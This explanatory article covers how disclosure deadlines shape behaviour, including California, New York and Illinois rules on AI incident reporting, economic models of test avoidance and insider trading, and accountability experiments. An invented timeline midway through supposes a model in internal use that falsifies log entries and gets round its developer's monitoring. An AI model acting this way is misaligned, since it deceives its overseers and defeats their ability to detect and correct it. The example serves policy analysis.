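# The timing of mandatory disclosure and how those who must disclose respond

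## What a disclosure deadline fixes

Mandatory disclosure is regulation that requires a person or firm to reveal information they could otherwise keep private. Candidates for office must name their donors, company directors must report trades in their own company's shares, and firms that plan a large merger must notify the competition authorities. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws imposing similar duties on developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models.

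Disclosure laws set both what information must come out and when. The date matters because information can only change a choice that hasn't been made yet. Voters can take a list of donors into account if they see it a week before an election, but a list published a month after the election can't affect the vote, though it may still help an investigator. Those who must disclose usually know the rule in advance and can plan around it, for instance by delaying an act until a deadline has passed or by looking less hard for bad news. How they respond may depend on whether the deadline falls before or after the choice that the information could affect.

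### The parts of a timing rule

A timing rule has up to five parts: a trigger, a reporting window, a recipient, a waiting period and a penalty for lateness.

The trigger is the event that starts the legal clock. In the simplest case, it is the act itself. US company insiders (officers, directors and holders of more than 10% of a class of the company's securities) must report most trades within two business days of the transaction, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) guide *Updated Investor Bulletin*. Insiders know when they have traded, so the start date is hard to dispute. Some deadlines are instead counted back from a future event. US campaign committees must report before each election, and when several states rescheduled their primaries in 2026, the reporting deadlines moved too, as the Federal Election Commission (FEC) explains in *Reporting deadlines change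 as states reschedule elections* (2026).

Accidents and security breaches are harder to date, because a firm may not notice one for weeks. Laws on them often count the deadline from discovery. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, which includes loss of control of a model causing injury. Because the deadline depends on discovery, such a rule can encourage test avoidance, which means not looking for bad news because the firm would have to disclose whatever it found.

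Under other rules, the deadline starts only when the firm has judged the event serious. A US listed company has four business days from its own finding that a cybersecurity incident is material, or important to investors. It must reach that finding "without unreasonable delay" after discovery, according to the law firm Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023). The firm therefore has some control over when the deadline starts, which legislators have tried to limit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. The act does not specify which applies when the two differ. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* avoids this ambiguity by using reasonable belief alone.

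A rule can also set two deadlines at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires a bank or other financial firm to report a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident after those 24 hours have passed, the same article gives it four hours from the classification. In effect, the 24-hour limit binds only firms that classify the incident within that time.

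The reporting window is the time between the trigger and the deadline. Policymakers choose its length and sometimes change it sharply. In 2002 the SEC set out to shorten the window for certain trades between insiders and their own companies from 45 days after the company's financial year ended to two business days after the trade. A short window gets information out sooner but leaves less time to establish the facts. The European Commission deals with this by asking for the report in stages: a brief first notice, a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report on causes and costs up to a month later. Windows can also shrink as a decision approaches. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, a Mississippi candidate in the mid-2010s who received $200 or more from one source in the last ten days before an election had to disclose it within 48 hours.

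The recipient of a mandatory disclosure may be a regulator, the people affected or the public. Under California's AI law, developers publish a safety report for each new model on their websites but send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature exempted the incident reports from public-records requests.

A waiting period is a time after notice during which the act may not go ahead. Few disclosure rules have one. Without one, a firm can satisfy a duty to give notice "before" an act by giving notice a minute earlier. Under *15 USC 18a*, the U.S. statute on merger notices, the parties to a large merger may not close the deal until 30 days after they file notice. If the competition authorities ask for more information in that time, they may extend the wait for up to 30 days after they receive it.

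Penalties for lateness differ in whether they grow with the delay. The U.S. Code sets a maximum penalty of $10,000 for each day that a party violates the merger rule, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adjusts that maximum for inflation. In July 2026, two medical-technology companies settled for $12 million in total after the FTC accused them of closing an acquisition without filing or waiting, according to Business Law Today's *A Cautionary Tale*. California's AI law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity. Once a developer has missed the deadline for reporting an incident, a further month of silence increases the penalty only if a court treats the length of the delay as part of the severity. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents.

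### Whose decision the deadline precedes

A decision point is the moment when someone makes a choice that the disclosed information could change. Disclosure is *advance* if it must come before the decision point, *concurrent* if it may come at the same time as the act it concerns, and *after-the-fact* if it is not due until after the decision point.

These labels mean little unless we say who is deciding. The discloser chooses whether to go ahead with the act, such as taking a donation, selling shares or releasing a model. An audience of voters, investors or buyers chooses how to respond. A regulator chooses whether to investigate, block the act or do nothing. The same report can come too late for one of these choices but in time for another. A report on an accident with an AI model cannot prevent that accident, but it can reach a regulator before the developer releases its next model. If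 the report is public, it can also reach customers before they decide to buy.

The audience may also need time to use what is disclosed. The Carter Center, a US organisation that promotes democracy, collects election standards, one of which is that donor reports should ideally be available early enough for opponents, the authorities or the public to investigate suspicious payments before the vote. Reports published on the eve of polling day would count as advance disclosure under the definition above but would not meet that standard.

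Four familiar kinds of report fall in different places:

| Report | Discloser's own act | Audience's choice | Regulator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor report before an election | After the campaign takes the money | Before the vote, for money received up to a cut-off date | Before any enforcement |
| Insider trade report | After the trade | Before other investors' later trades | Before any investigation |
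| Merger notice | Before the deal closes | None: the filing is confidential | Before the choice to challenge the deal |
| AI model report in California | Before the release or at the same moment | Before customers get access or at the same moment | No approval to give |

Under a single schedule, donor reports can disclose some money before a vote and some after it. For the election of 3 November 2026, the last regular report before the vote was due on 22 October and covered money received up to 14 October, according to the FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)*. Money received from 15 October went into a report due on 3 December. An older FEC guide describes separate 48-hour notices, which partly fill this gap for last-minute contributions to candidates.

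The AI model report is the only one of the four that the law allows to be exactly concurrent. The California Legislature requires it "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and defines deployment as making the model available to third parties for use. A developer may therefore use a model internally for months before the report is due, so the public report can come after the developer has made its choices about internal use.

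### The five dates of a reportable event

Any event that a firm must report can have five dates: when it occurred, when the firm detected it, when the firm judged it reportable, when the firm notified the recipient, and when the public learned of it. They usually fall in that order, but a company may announce a cyber incident before deciding whether it is material. Gerding (2024), in a statement as an SEC official, pointed out that such a company must still make that decision without unreasonable delay.

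Regulators can check whether a report is on time only if they know the date from which the deadline runs. The European Commission requires financial firms to state in their first notice when they detected and classified an incident, and their next report must give the time it occurred. The California Legislature requires an incident report to include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, from which the 15 days run. Unless the Office of Emergency Services asks for that date too, officials cannot tell from the report alone whether it arrived on time.

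The following timeline is invented but follows the California rules. It assumes an incident that poses no imminent danger to life, since the law allows only 24 hours for those that do.

| Date | Event | Who knows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2027 | **Occurrence.** During internal use, a model falsifies log entries and gets round the developer's monitoring | Nobody |
| 20 April 2027 | **Detection.** An engineer finds the false entries | The developer |
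| 28 April 2027 | **Judgement.** The safety team concludes that the event meets the legal definition | The developer |
| 5 May 2027 | **Notice.** The developer reports to the Office of Emergency Services | The developer and the state |
| 1 June 2027 | The developer releases a new model, with the required report | The developer and the state |
| 1 January 2028 | **Publication.** The Office includes the incident in its annual summary | The public, without names |

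The developer has met its deadline, on the fifteenth day after detection. The public learns of the event ten months after it happened, and only from an anonymised, aggregated summary. Customers who chose the new model in June did not know about the event. The law required the report that accompanied the release to summarise the developer's risk assessments for the new model, but not to cover past incidents. The state knew of the event by June, but the law gave it no power to delay the release. The developer could have told the public sooner but was not required to.

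The developer might also argue that it "discovered" a critical safety incident only on 28 April, when its staff concluded that the event qualified as one. On that reading, the notice would be due on 13 May, and if the internal review took longer, the deadline would be even later.

New York's law would probably bring the notice forward. If the log entries alone supported a reasonable belief, the 72 hours would end on 23 April. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The same deadline would apply in Illinois, where the governor signed a law in July 2026 that takes effect on the same day as New York's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the first public summary in New York is due from January 2028, and the engrossed text of the Illinois bill allowed until January 2029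 for the first one there. An Illinois regulator could therefore hear of the invented incident 12 days sooner than California's, and the Illinois public up to a year later than California's.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence on how people respond to disclosure dates comes from several fields. In a formal model, a theorist works out each party's best choices from assumptions about what they know and want. This can explain why someone would delay a disclosure, or why an earlier deadline might backfire. It gives little indication of how large the effect would be, and whether the result holds depends on how closely real people resemble those in the model.

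Controlled experiments come closer to showing cause. Researchers can tell some participants, chosen at random, before they make a choice that they will have to explain it, and tell the rest only afterwards. They can then attribute a difference between the groups to the timing. But the stakes are usually small, and participants do not have lawyers or months to rearrange their affairs.

Elections have real stakes but offer few clean comparisons for studying deadline avoidance, which is arranging an act or a filing so that disclosure falls after the decision point. Campaigns tend to raise and spend more as polling day approaches, whatever the reporting schedule, so a burst of money just after a cut-off is weak evidence of avoidance. Even a postponed election does not separate the effect of the reporting deadline from that of the approaching vote, because the deadline moves with the vote.

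A change in the law can give researchers a natural experiment, in which they compare otherwise similar cases under the old deadline and the new one. The 2002 change that shortened the deadline for insider reports is an example. But legislators seldom change one thing at a time. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a broad overhaul of US corporate law, that same summer, so an effect that appears to come from the shorter deadline may come from another part of the Act.

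Rules with a waiting period are the best place to study how regulators use advance notice and how firms restructure their deals to avoid giving it. They are less useful for studying deterrence, because a merger that lawyers talk their client out of leaves no filing.

Records of safety reports, such as those on medical devices or industrial accidents, can show how many reports arrived late and by how much, but not what firms never looked for or never reported. Analysts often have to measure the delay from a trigger date that the firm itself supplied. The public record for AI is narrower. Anyone can compare the day a developer released a model with the day it published the safety report, but nobody outside government can check the timing of the incident reports that the three states require unless a developer or an official chooses to release them.

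## What formal models predict

The effect of a disclosure date is easiest to see in a model with one actor, one act and one audience. Suppose a candidate is considering a donation from an unpopular industry. Taking the money brings a benefit B. If voters learn of the donation before the election, the candidate loses L from their reaction. If they learn of it afterwards, the candidate loses dL, where d is between 0 and 1. The later loss is smaller because this election is already over, but it is not zero because there may be another.

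Under an after-the-fact rule, taking the money yields B − dL, so the candidate refuses it only if B is less than dL. Under an advance rule, the candidate has three options. Taking the money openly yields B − L, and refusing it yields nothing. The third option is deadline avoidance, such as taking the money after the reporting cut-off or through a group that reports later. Avoidance brings trouble and legal fees equivalent to c, so it yields B − c − dL. The candidate therefore refuses the money only if B is less than both L and c + dL.

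Let B be 10, L be 30 and d be 0.2. Under an after-the-fact rule, the candidate loses 6 but still gains 4 overall, so the rule doesn't deter the candidate from taking the money. Under an advance rule, taking the money openly would bring a net loss of 20, but avoiding the deadline would yield 4 − c. The advance rule therefore deters the candidate only if the burden of avoidance, c, is more than 4. If c is 3, the candidate avoids the deadline and gains 1, and voters learn of the donation no sooner than under the after-the-fact rule.

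Moving the deadline forward stops only those acts whose benefit lies between dL and the smaller of L and c + dL. When the avoidance cost c is 3, these are acts worth between 6 and 9. The old rule already deterred acts worth less than 6, and actors with more than 9 to gain will avoid the new one. A legislature could instead increase the loss from late disclosure. If d were 0.4, for example because elections were more frequent, that loss would be 12, and an after-the-fact rule would be enough to deter an act worth 10.

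This model assumes that the actor already knows whatever there is to disclose, that the audience draws no conclusion from silence, and that the audience is right to dislike the act. Economists have built models that drop each of these assumptions, and some of those models reverse the case for early disclosure.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A firm can only disclose hazards it knows about, and it often has to pay to find out. Suppose a product sells for 100 if buyers know it is safe and 40 if they know it is hazardous. The product is equally likely to be either, and the firm can find out which by paying 5 for a test.

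In a simple example, a firm's product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 40 to buyers, and a test to find out which costs the firm 5. If the law makes firms disclose their findings, buyers assume that a silent firm has not tested, and they pay it the average value, 70. A firm that tests also receives 70 on average but keeps only 65 after paying for the test, so no firm tests.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm can test its product, announce a good result and withhold a bad one. While buyers still pay 70 for a product with no announced result, a firm that tests receives 85 on average, or 80 after paying for the test, so firms start testing. As they do, failed products make up a larger share of those without an announced result, and buyers lower the price they will pay for them. In the end every firm tests, and products without an announced result sell for 40 because all of them are hazardous.

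| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a silent firm's product | 70 | 40 |
| Average income with a test, after its cost | 65 | 65 |
| Income without a test | 70 | 40 |
| Outcome | No firm tests | Every firm tests |

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) presents a result it calls paradoxical: sellers fail to test and disclose only when the law requires disclosure, so buyers are better informed without the duty than with it.

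Informing buyers is not always worth the cost of the test, though. In the example, every product sells under either rule, and the test only changes the price. Firms as a group lose 5 per product when they all test. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, separated "mere foreknowledge" of this kind from information that raises the value of what is sold. In Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and mandatory disclosure is the better rule for sellers. But buyers may need the freedom to keep silent. A mining company that had to tell landowners about any ore before buying their land would have little reason to look for it.

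A small change to the example shows when a firm would test even under a duty to disclose. Suppose each product costs 60 to supply, and the firm can test before it spends that money. Without a test, it earns 70 − 60 = 10. With a test, it earns 40 on a safe product and nothing on a hazardous one, which it drops. Its average earnings are then 20, or 15 after paying for the test. The firm now tests because the result lets it avoid supplying a hazardous product at a loss.

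A firm may skip a worthwhile test when other people share the gain. If discovering a hazard in the original example would spare bystanders harm worth 20, the test is worth 10 to them on average and costs only 5. The firm still doesn't test, because it receives none of that benefit. Customers can share the gain too. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, prove that if demand is linear, a firm under mandatory disclosure captures only half of the social value of learning about a risk.

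Their model also allows the cost of testing to differ between firms. Write h for the harm a product does, π(h) for the profit when buyers know h, and s for the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm's product. The value of a test to the firm is then:

- under mandatory disclosure, the average of π(h) minus π(average h);
- under voluntary disclosure, the average of π(h) − π(s) over all possible results, counting every result worse than s as zero.

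Polinsky and Shavell show that a test is always worth more to the firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, so more firms test under a voluntary rule. In the numerical example, the test is worth 30 under voluntary disclosure and 0 under mandatory disclosure.

But voluntary disclosure no longer reveals everything firms know once some of them find testing too expensive. Suppose 60% of firms can test for 5 and the rest would have to pay 50. The silent firms are then the 40% of all firms that have not tested and the 30% that have tested and found a hazard. Buyers pay about 57 for a silent firm's product, which is more than a product known to be hazardous is worth and less than an untested one is worth. Polinsky and Shavell therefore conclude that either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, while voluntary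 disclosure gives them more reason to get it.

#### The assumptions behind test avoidance

The argument holds only if buyers cannot tell an untested product from one whose maker is hiding a bad result. If they could, they would pay 70 for the untested product under either rule, and no firm in the example would test. Firms must also be able to prove a good result, for instance by having an independent body confirm it.

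The state must have some chance of finding out what a firm knows, because otherwise the firm could test in secret and hide a bad result whatever the law required. Polinsky and Shavell justify this assumption by pointing to subpoenas and testimony under oath, which private auditors cannot use. Stronger enforcement makes concealment riskier but also gives firms more reason not to create a record in the first place.

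The basic model assumes that firms know nothing about their own product before they test it, but real firms often have suspicions. If the firms that skip a test tend to be those that expect bad news, buyers should pay less than 70 for an untested product, which pushes firms back towards testing. Prior knowledge also weakens Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure by sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate, a mandatory rule no longer produces the best outcome, and a voluntary rule sometimes does better.

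The effect of the disclosure rules also depends on liability. If a firm must compensate every customer it harms, customers have no reason to care about the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find that the two rules have the same effect. If the firm pays only when it has been careless, the original results hold, because firms take the required care and then owe nothing.

Requiring the test as well as the disclosure removes the problem in the example. Every firm pays 5, every buyer learns the result, and a firm can't gain by staying ignorant. In practice, a regulator has to specify which test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of US bicycle makers, who must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but need not test how long the brake cables last. A firm can still avoid learning about anything outside the specified test, and a law on mandatory testing of AI models would have the same problem. If sellers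 design the test instead, simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, according to *Test Design*, and a social planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass.

None of these models compares one deadline with another, but they imply that an earlier deadline makes it less profitable to sell a product with a known hazard and more attractive not to look for one. If a firm has to disclose its findings only after the sale, disclosure is in effect voluntary at the time of sale. The firm can test, advertise a good result and withhold a bad one until the report is due. That restores most of its reason to test, less whatever it will lose when it later reports.

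### Trades that insiders report afterwards or announce beforehand

Company insiders trade repeatedly, so a report that comes too late to affect one trade can still affect the next. The standard model of informed trading, which Albert Kyle published in 1985, does not require insiders to report their trades. In the model, an insider who knows that a share is underpriced buys gradually, hiding the purchases among other traders' orders, and the price rises slowly towards the share's true value.

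*Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) models an insider who must disclose each trade after making it. Suppose a share trades at $50, the insider knows it is worth $56, and the insider always buys 100 shares for each dollar of difference. Disclosing a purchase of 600 shares would then reveal the true value, so the price would jump to $56 and the insider could make no further profit.

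The insider responds by adding a random amount to each trade, which Huddart and colleagues call dissimulation. Other traders then can't be sure whether a purchase of 600 shares means that the share is underpriced by $4 or by $8. The random part sometimes outweighs the rest of the trade, so the insider sells shares they know are underpriced. The insider gives up some profit now to protect profit later.

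Even with this noise, the reporting duty makes prices reflect the insider's information sooner than in Kyle's model, and the insider earns less. In terms of the candidate's choice above, d is fairly high because the insider wants to trade again. An insider who plans only one trade has no later profit to protect, so in this model an after-the-fact report would not change what that insider does. The duty may also have different effects when insiders keep receiving new private information, as executives do. Much of the research since Kyle has assumed that private information arrives only once, but *Kyle Meets Friedman* drops this assumption in its own model of reporting after a trade.

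In *Reducing the Profitability of Corporate Insider Trading Through Pretrading Disclosure*, Fried (1998) proposed that insiders publicly announce a trade shortly before sending the order to their broker, so that other investors could respond first. If the announcement in the example above lifted the price from $50 to $54, the insider would make $2 a share instead of $6. Fried argued that the government could then drop some of its other restrictions on insiders. Fried calculated that US insiders were making almost $5 billion a year from inside information, even though the government had raised penalties and spent more on enforcement in the 1980s. *Advance Disclosure of Managers' Stock Trades* (Fried, 2006) made the case again, arguing that executives were still earning billions a year from inside information despite the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. South Korea now requires insiders to announce large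 trades in advance.

*Advance Disclosure of Insider Trading* (Lenkey 2014) models an insider who must announce a trade in advance, without knowing what price it will fetch. Because of that risk, the insider trades less aggressively on private information. Outsiders are then less likely to lose money to someone better informed, and both sides tend to be better off. But prices contain less of the insider's information, and managers have a reason to take excessive risks. *Revisiting advance disclosure of insider trading* (2019) corrected the mathematics, showing that the model has a solution only under a certain condition, and then exactly one rather than the several the original article had allowed for.

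The effect on prices depends on what the insider has to announce. *Disclosing and Cooling-Off* analyses rules that require insiders to disclose a trading plan when they adopt it and then wait before trading. In that model, disclosure makes prices more informative, the opposite of Lenkey's result, and has mixed effects on welfare. Theory therefore gives fairly good reason to expect advance notice to change how insiders trade, but is a much weaker guide to whether markets as a whole would gain.

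Theory also suggests that few insiders would choose to announce their trades in advance. Henderson, Jagolinzer and Muller (2008) infer from earlier theory that an insider with private information gains no strategic advantage by doing so.

### When disclosure makes experts conform

In the models discussed so far, the actor has something to hide. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) shows that even an expert who is trying to do a good job may behave worse when observed. It distinguishes between revealing what the expert did and revealing how it turned out.

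In a numerical example, an expert must prepare for either a boom or a slump, which are equally likely. Half of all experts are good and half are bad, and they don't know which they are. A good expert always recognises a coming boom, but does no better than a coin toss when a slump is coming. A bad expert does no better than a coin toss either way. Experts care only about whether others think they are good.

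If the employer learns only whether the expert was right, each expert does best by following the evidence, and the choice is right five times in eight. After a success, the employer also raises its estimate of the chance that the expert is good from a half to three fifths.

If the employer also sees the choice, the employer knows that an expert who prepares for a slump before a boom is bad, because a good one would have seen the boom coming. Preparing for a boom never damages an expert's reputation as much. An expert whose evidence points to a slump therefore prepares for a boom. Once every expert prepares for a boom, the choice is right only half the time and the employer learns nothing about who is good.

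This happens only when one kind of evidence makes the expert look much better than the other kind does. If good experts in the example could recognise a coming slump at least three quarters of the time, both good and bad experts would go back to following their evidence. Revealing the choice would then do no harm and would help the employer judge the expert's ability.

Timing matters because the fear of being proved wrong discourages experts from conforming. The more likely the employer is to see the result, the more openly an expert can work without being tempted to conform. Prat concludes that an action, or an intention to act, should not become public before its consequences do. Sweden's freedom of information law roughly follows this principle, since citizens have no right to information about a public decision until officials have carried it out.

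Prat's article offers little evidence for its mechanism. It cites a comparison in which US pension funds, whose managers explain their strategies to clients, earned lower returns than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at results. But the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways. Central banks that began publishing transcripts of their meetings provide a closer test.

The conclusion is also limited because Prat's experts, unlike the candidate in the opening model, have no private benefit to gain from a bad decision. Early disclosure may deter a candidate from taking a donation, but it may also deter committee members from saying what they think if their discussions will soon be made public. A rule that covers both facts and advice can have both effects.

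### Holding news back until just before a deadline

Someone who chooses when to release information before a fixed deadline, such as an election, also chooses how long others have to check it. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2018) modelled this choice in *When to Drop a Bombshell*. In the model, a political opponent receives a damaging story about a candidate at a random time. The opponent knows whether the story is likely to hold up, but voters do not. After the opponent releases it, voters gradually learn more about it.

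An opponent with a true story gains from scrutiny and publishes at once, while one with a false story prefers to leave voters little time to check it. Voters would ignore late stories if all of them were false, but some true stories are discovered late, so late stories remain partly believable. In equilibrium, an opponent with a false story sometimes publishes late and sometimes never publishes. Publishing earlier would make the story more credible but also more likely to be exposed.

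Gratton and colleagues illustrate the model with voters who initially think the candidate is equally likely to be fit or unfit for office. Material arrives at an average rate of once per campaign, and scrutiny exposes false stories at an average rate of twice per campaign. Their formulas then imply that no false story appears in the first 46% of the campaign. Opponents with true material receive it in time in 63% of campaigns and always publish it before the vote. Opponents with false material receive it just as often but publish in only 28% of campaigns. When a story comes out three quarters of the way through the campaign, voters at first give it a 43% chance of being true, compared with 34% for one that comes out at the last moment.

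Researchers tested the prediction on 15 scandals involving US presidents in their first terms between 1977 and 2008. As predicted, false scandals tended to appear later than real ones. Over whole terms the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.114), but in the last 60 weeks before an election it was much clearer (p = 0.003). The second result is based on only ten scandals, and the researchers themselves had to decide which scandals were real.

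Gratton and colleagues also examined US companies selling shares to the public for the first time. A company controls how long investors have between the announcement and the first day of trading. Companies whose shares later did worse than the market had tended to leave less time. The data fitted the exact pattern the model predicts when performance was measured after five years, but only the general tendency when it was measured after three. They acknowledge that the data cannot show whether weaker companies chose the shorter period strategically.

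Models with other assumptions can predict the opposite. Gratton and colleagues describe a two-period model by Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz in which audiences respond more favourably to later disclosures. In that model, the audience can verify information immediately, so an early release brings no extra scrutiny. Late timing should therefore arouse suspicion mainly when a claim takes time to check, as with a safety report based on months of testing. A donor's name and the size of a gift usually take little time to check.

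Under a mandatory rule, the people with most reason to use the whole reporting window are therefore those whose reports would not survive examination.

### Predictions that data can test

The models predict different responses to a change in the rules, which makes it possible to check them against evidence.

| Change in the rule | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline moves to before the decision point | Acts decline most where avoidance is expensive; elsewhere they move past the cut-off or into forms that report later | Acts decline just as much where avoidance is cheap |
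| Firms must disclose findings but need not test | Firms test less, and good findings become rarer as well as bad ones | Firms test as much as before and disclose more hazards |
| Insiders must report sooner after trading | Insiders who trade repeatedly earn less, and more of their trades go against their own information | Profits and trading patterns stay the same |
| Insiders must announce trades beforehand | Insiders trade less aggressively on private information | Insiders trade as much and earn as much as before |
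| Experts' choices become public before the results | Experts conform more, especially where results take years to appear | Experts disagree as often as before |
| Disclosers choose when to publish before a fixed decision | Claims published closest to the decision hold up worst | Late claims hold up as well as early ones |

Some of these predictions are hard to tell apart. If a new law leads to fewer reported hazards, products may have become safer or firms may have stopped testing for hazards. Researchers can separate the two only if they know how many tests firms ran. Donations may fall before a cut-off because donors decide not to give or because they wait until after it. The model predicts the same drop in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only by tracking later donations.

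The size of each effect depends on quantities the models take as given, above all how difficult avoidance is and what share of the loss remains when the audience learns late. Both probably vary from law to law. For example, lawyers may be able to restructure a merger within weeks, while a candidate who needs money for advertising before polling day can't wait for it.

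## Controlled experiments on being held to account before or after a choice

Psychologists have studied whether expecting to explain a choice changes how carefully people think about it, an effect that the formal models leave out. They call this expectation accountability. In a typical experiment, participants expect to justify their views to a stranger, which is very different from a legal duty to disclose.

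### Learning of the duty before or after seeing the evidence

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published an experiment in which 72 people acted as jurors in the case of a man suspected of murder. Jurors who pay little attention tend to hold on to their first impression, so the order of the evidence can change their verdict, which psychologists call a primacy effect. Tetlock varied this order, and whether and when participants learned that they would have to justify their verdict. According to Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, those who learned this before reading the evidence remembered more of it and showed no primacy effect. Those who learned it only after reading were swayed by the order, much like people who did not expect to justify anything.

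Tetlock divided the 72 people among several combinations of order and warning, so each group was small. But a later experiment with a different task produced the same pattern. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and asked them to predict the same people's answers to 16 more. Some participants learned before seeing the first answers that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned this afterwards, and the rest answered anonymously. Those who knew from the start predicted more accurately than either of the other groups and had a more realistic idea of how often they were right. Because the predictions could be checked, this experiment is better evidence than the mock jury that an early warning improves judgement and doesn't merely alter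 it.

In both experiments, the people who learned "afterwards" that they would be held to account had seen the evidence but not yet given their answer. They could still have changed their minds, so by the definitions used for disclosure laws the warning came before the decision point. The warning still came too late to help, presumably because they had formed an impression while reading. A firm might react similarly if a regulator asked it to explain a decision after its staff had finished their analysis but before the board had voted. But firms know about most disclosure duties long before they begin the analysis.

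These experiments varied when people learned they would have to explain a judgement, but the explanation was always due afterwards. Other researchers have varied the timing of the explanation itself. *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of jury verdict procedures, describes research in which mock judges had to give their reasons either before or after reaching a verdict. Giving reasons beforehand substantially reduced the influence of emotion on the verdict, while giving them afterwards did not. Most countries that require a reasoned verdict ask for the reasons afterwards. Little research exists on this question, though, and a less emotional verdict is not necessarily more accurate.

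### Self-criticism before a choice and self-justification after it

A larger experiment helps explain why the order matters. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. Participants rated each policy and spent several minutes writing down their thoughts about it, half of them before giving their ratings and half afterwards.

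Some participants believed that all their answers were anonymous. The others learned, before giving their ratings, that they would have to defend them in a recorded conversation with another participant. Some of them were told that this person was liberal, some that the person was conservative, and the rest nothing about the person's views.

Trained scorers rated the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the writer saw only one side of the question, and a score of 3 meant that the writer recognised different considerations without connecting them. The average scores were as follows:

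| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a stand | Thoughts written after taking a stand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who wrote first, for an audience whose views they did not know, gave the most complex answers. Tetlock and colleagues call this preemptive self-criticism, meaning that the writers looked for objections to their own position before somebody else could raise them. Their average score was 2.05, which is near the bottom of the scale but 0.49 points above the average for people who wrote first and expected no audience. The reported test statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider large.

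Among people who had already taken a stand, expecting to explain it had the opposite effect. Those facing an audience with unknown views scored 0.25 points lower on complexity of thought than those facing no audience, or about 0.8 standard deviations. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering, because participants mostly looked for reasons they had been right. The effect required both a commitment and the prospect of having to defend it. People who expected no audience wrote equally complex thoughts whether they took a stand before or after writing them.

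The one-sidedness does not seem to have been only for show, since participants had been told that their written thoughts were confidential and that their partner would see only the ratings. Tetlock and colleagues could not tell whether people were persuading themselves or rehearsing for the conversation, and both may have been happening.

The people who defended themselves had known about the conversation all along, so an early warning did not make their reasoning balanced when they wrote it down only after committing themselves. This is the most useful detail for disclosure rules, because a firm that knows it must publish its reasons may likewise produce a one-sided account if it writes the account after the decision. The same concern applies to safety reports written after an AI developer has decided to launch a model. The experiment cannot show that the decision itself would be worse,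 because the questions about capital punishment and tuition fees had no correct answer.

#### When the audience's views are known

Participants who knew their audience's politics were more inclined to agree with the audience than to think harder. They rated policies on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant more liberal views. Among people who wrote down their thoughts before giving ratings, those expecting no audience averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative averaged 4.37. People who rated the policies before writing anything showed no such shift. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected people to conform without having to think about it.

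This resembles the conformity in Prat's model of experts, although Prat's experts conform to protect a reputation for ability and these participants may have wanted to avoid an argument. It also limits what an early duty to explain can achieve, because candidates usually know what voters dislike and firms have a good idea of what their regulators want to read. They are therefore more often in the position of the participants who adjusted their views than of those who criticised their own.

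Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that self-critical thinking is most likely under fairly narrow conditions. People have to learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares more about how people reached their judgement than about the result. A legislature can set the date by which people know of a duty, but it has much less control over what the audience wants.

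Thinking harder can also make a judgement worse. Tetlock and Boettger gave 160 undergraduates a short description of a student, or of a patient in psychotherapy, and asked for a prediction. For example, a student who studies 31 hours a week seems likely to get high grades. When participants also read that the student played tennis and was cheerful, they made less extreme predictions, though these facts were irrelevant. Participants who expected to justify their predictions were more affected by both irrelevant facts and additional relevant ones, but were no better at judging which facts mattered.

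#### Later tests with professionals

Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on how individuals make decisions, but warned that the results do not always carry over to public administration. About 83% of the research took place in laboratories, and 73% used mostly students. The effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals.

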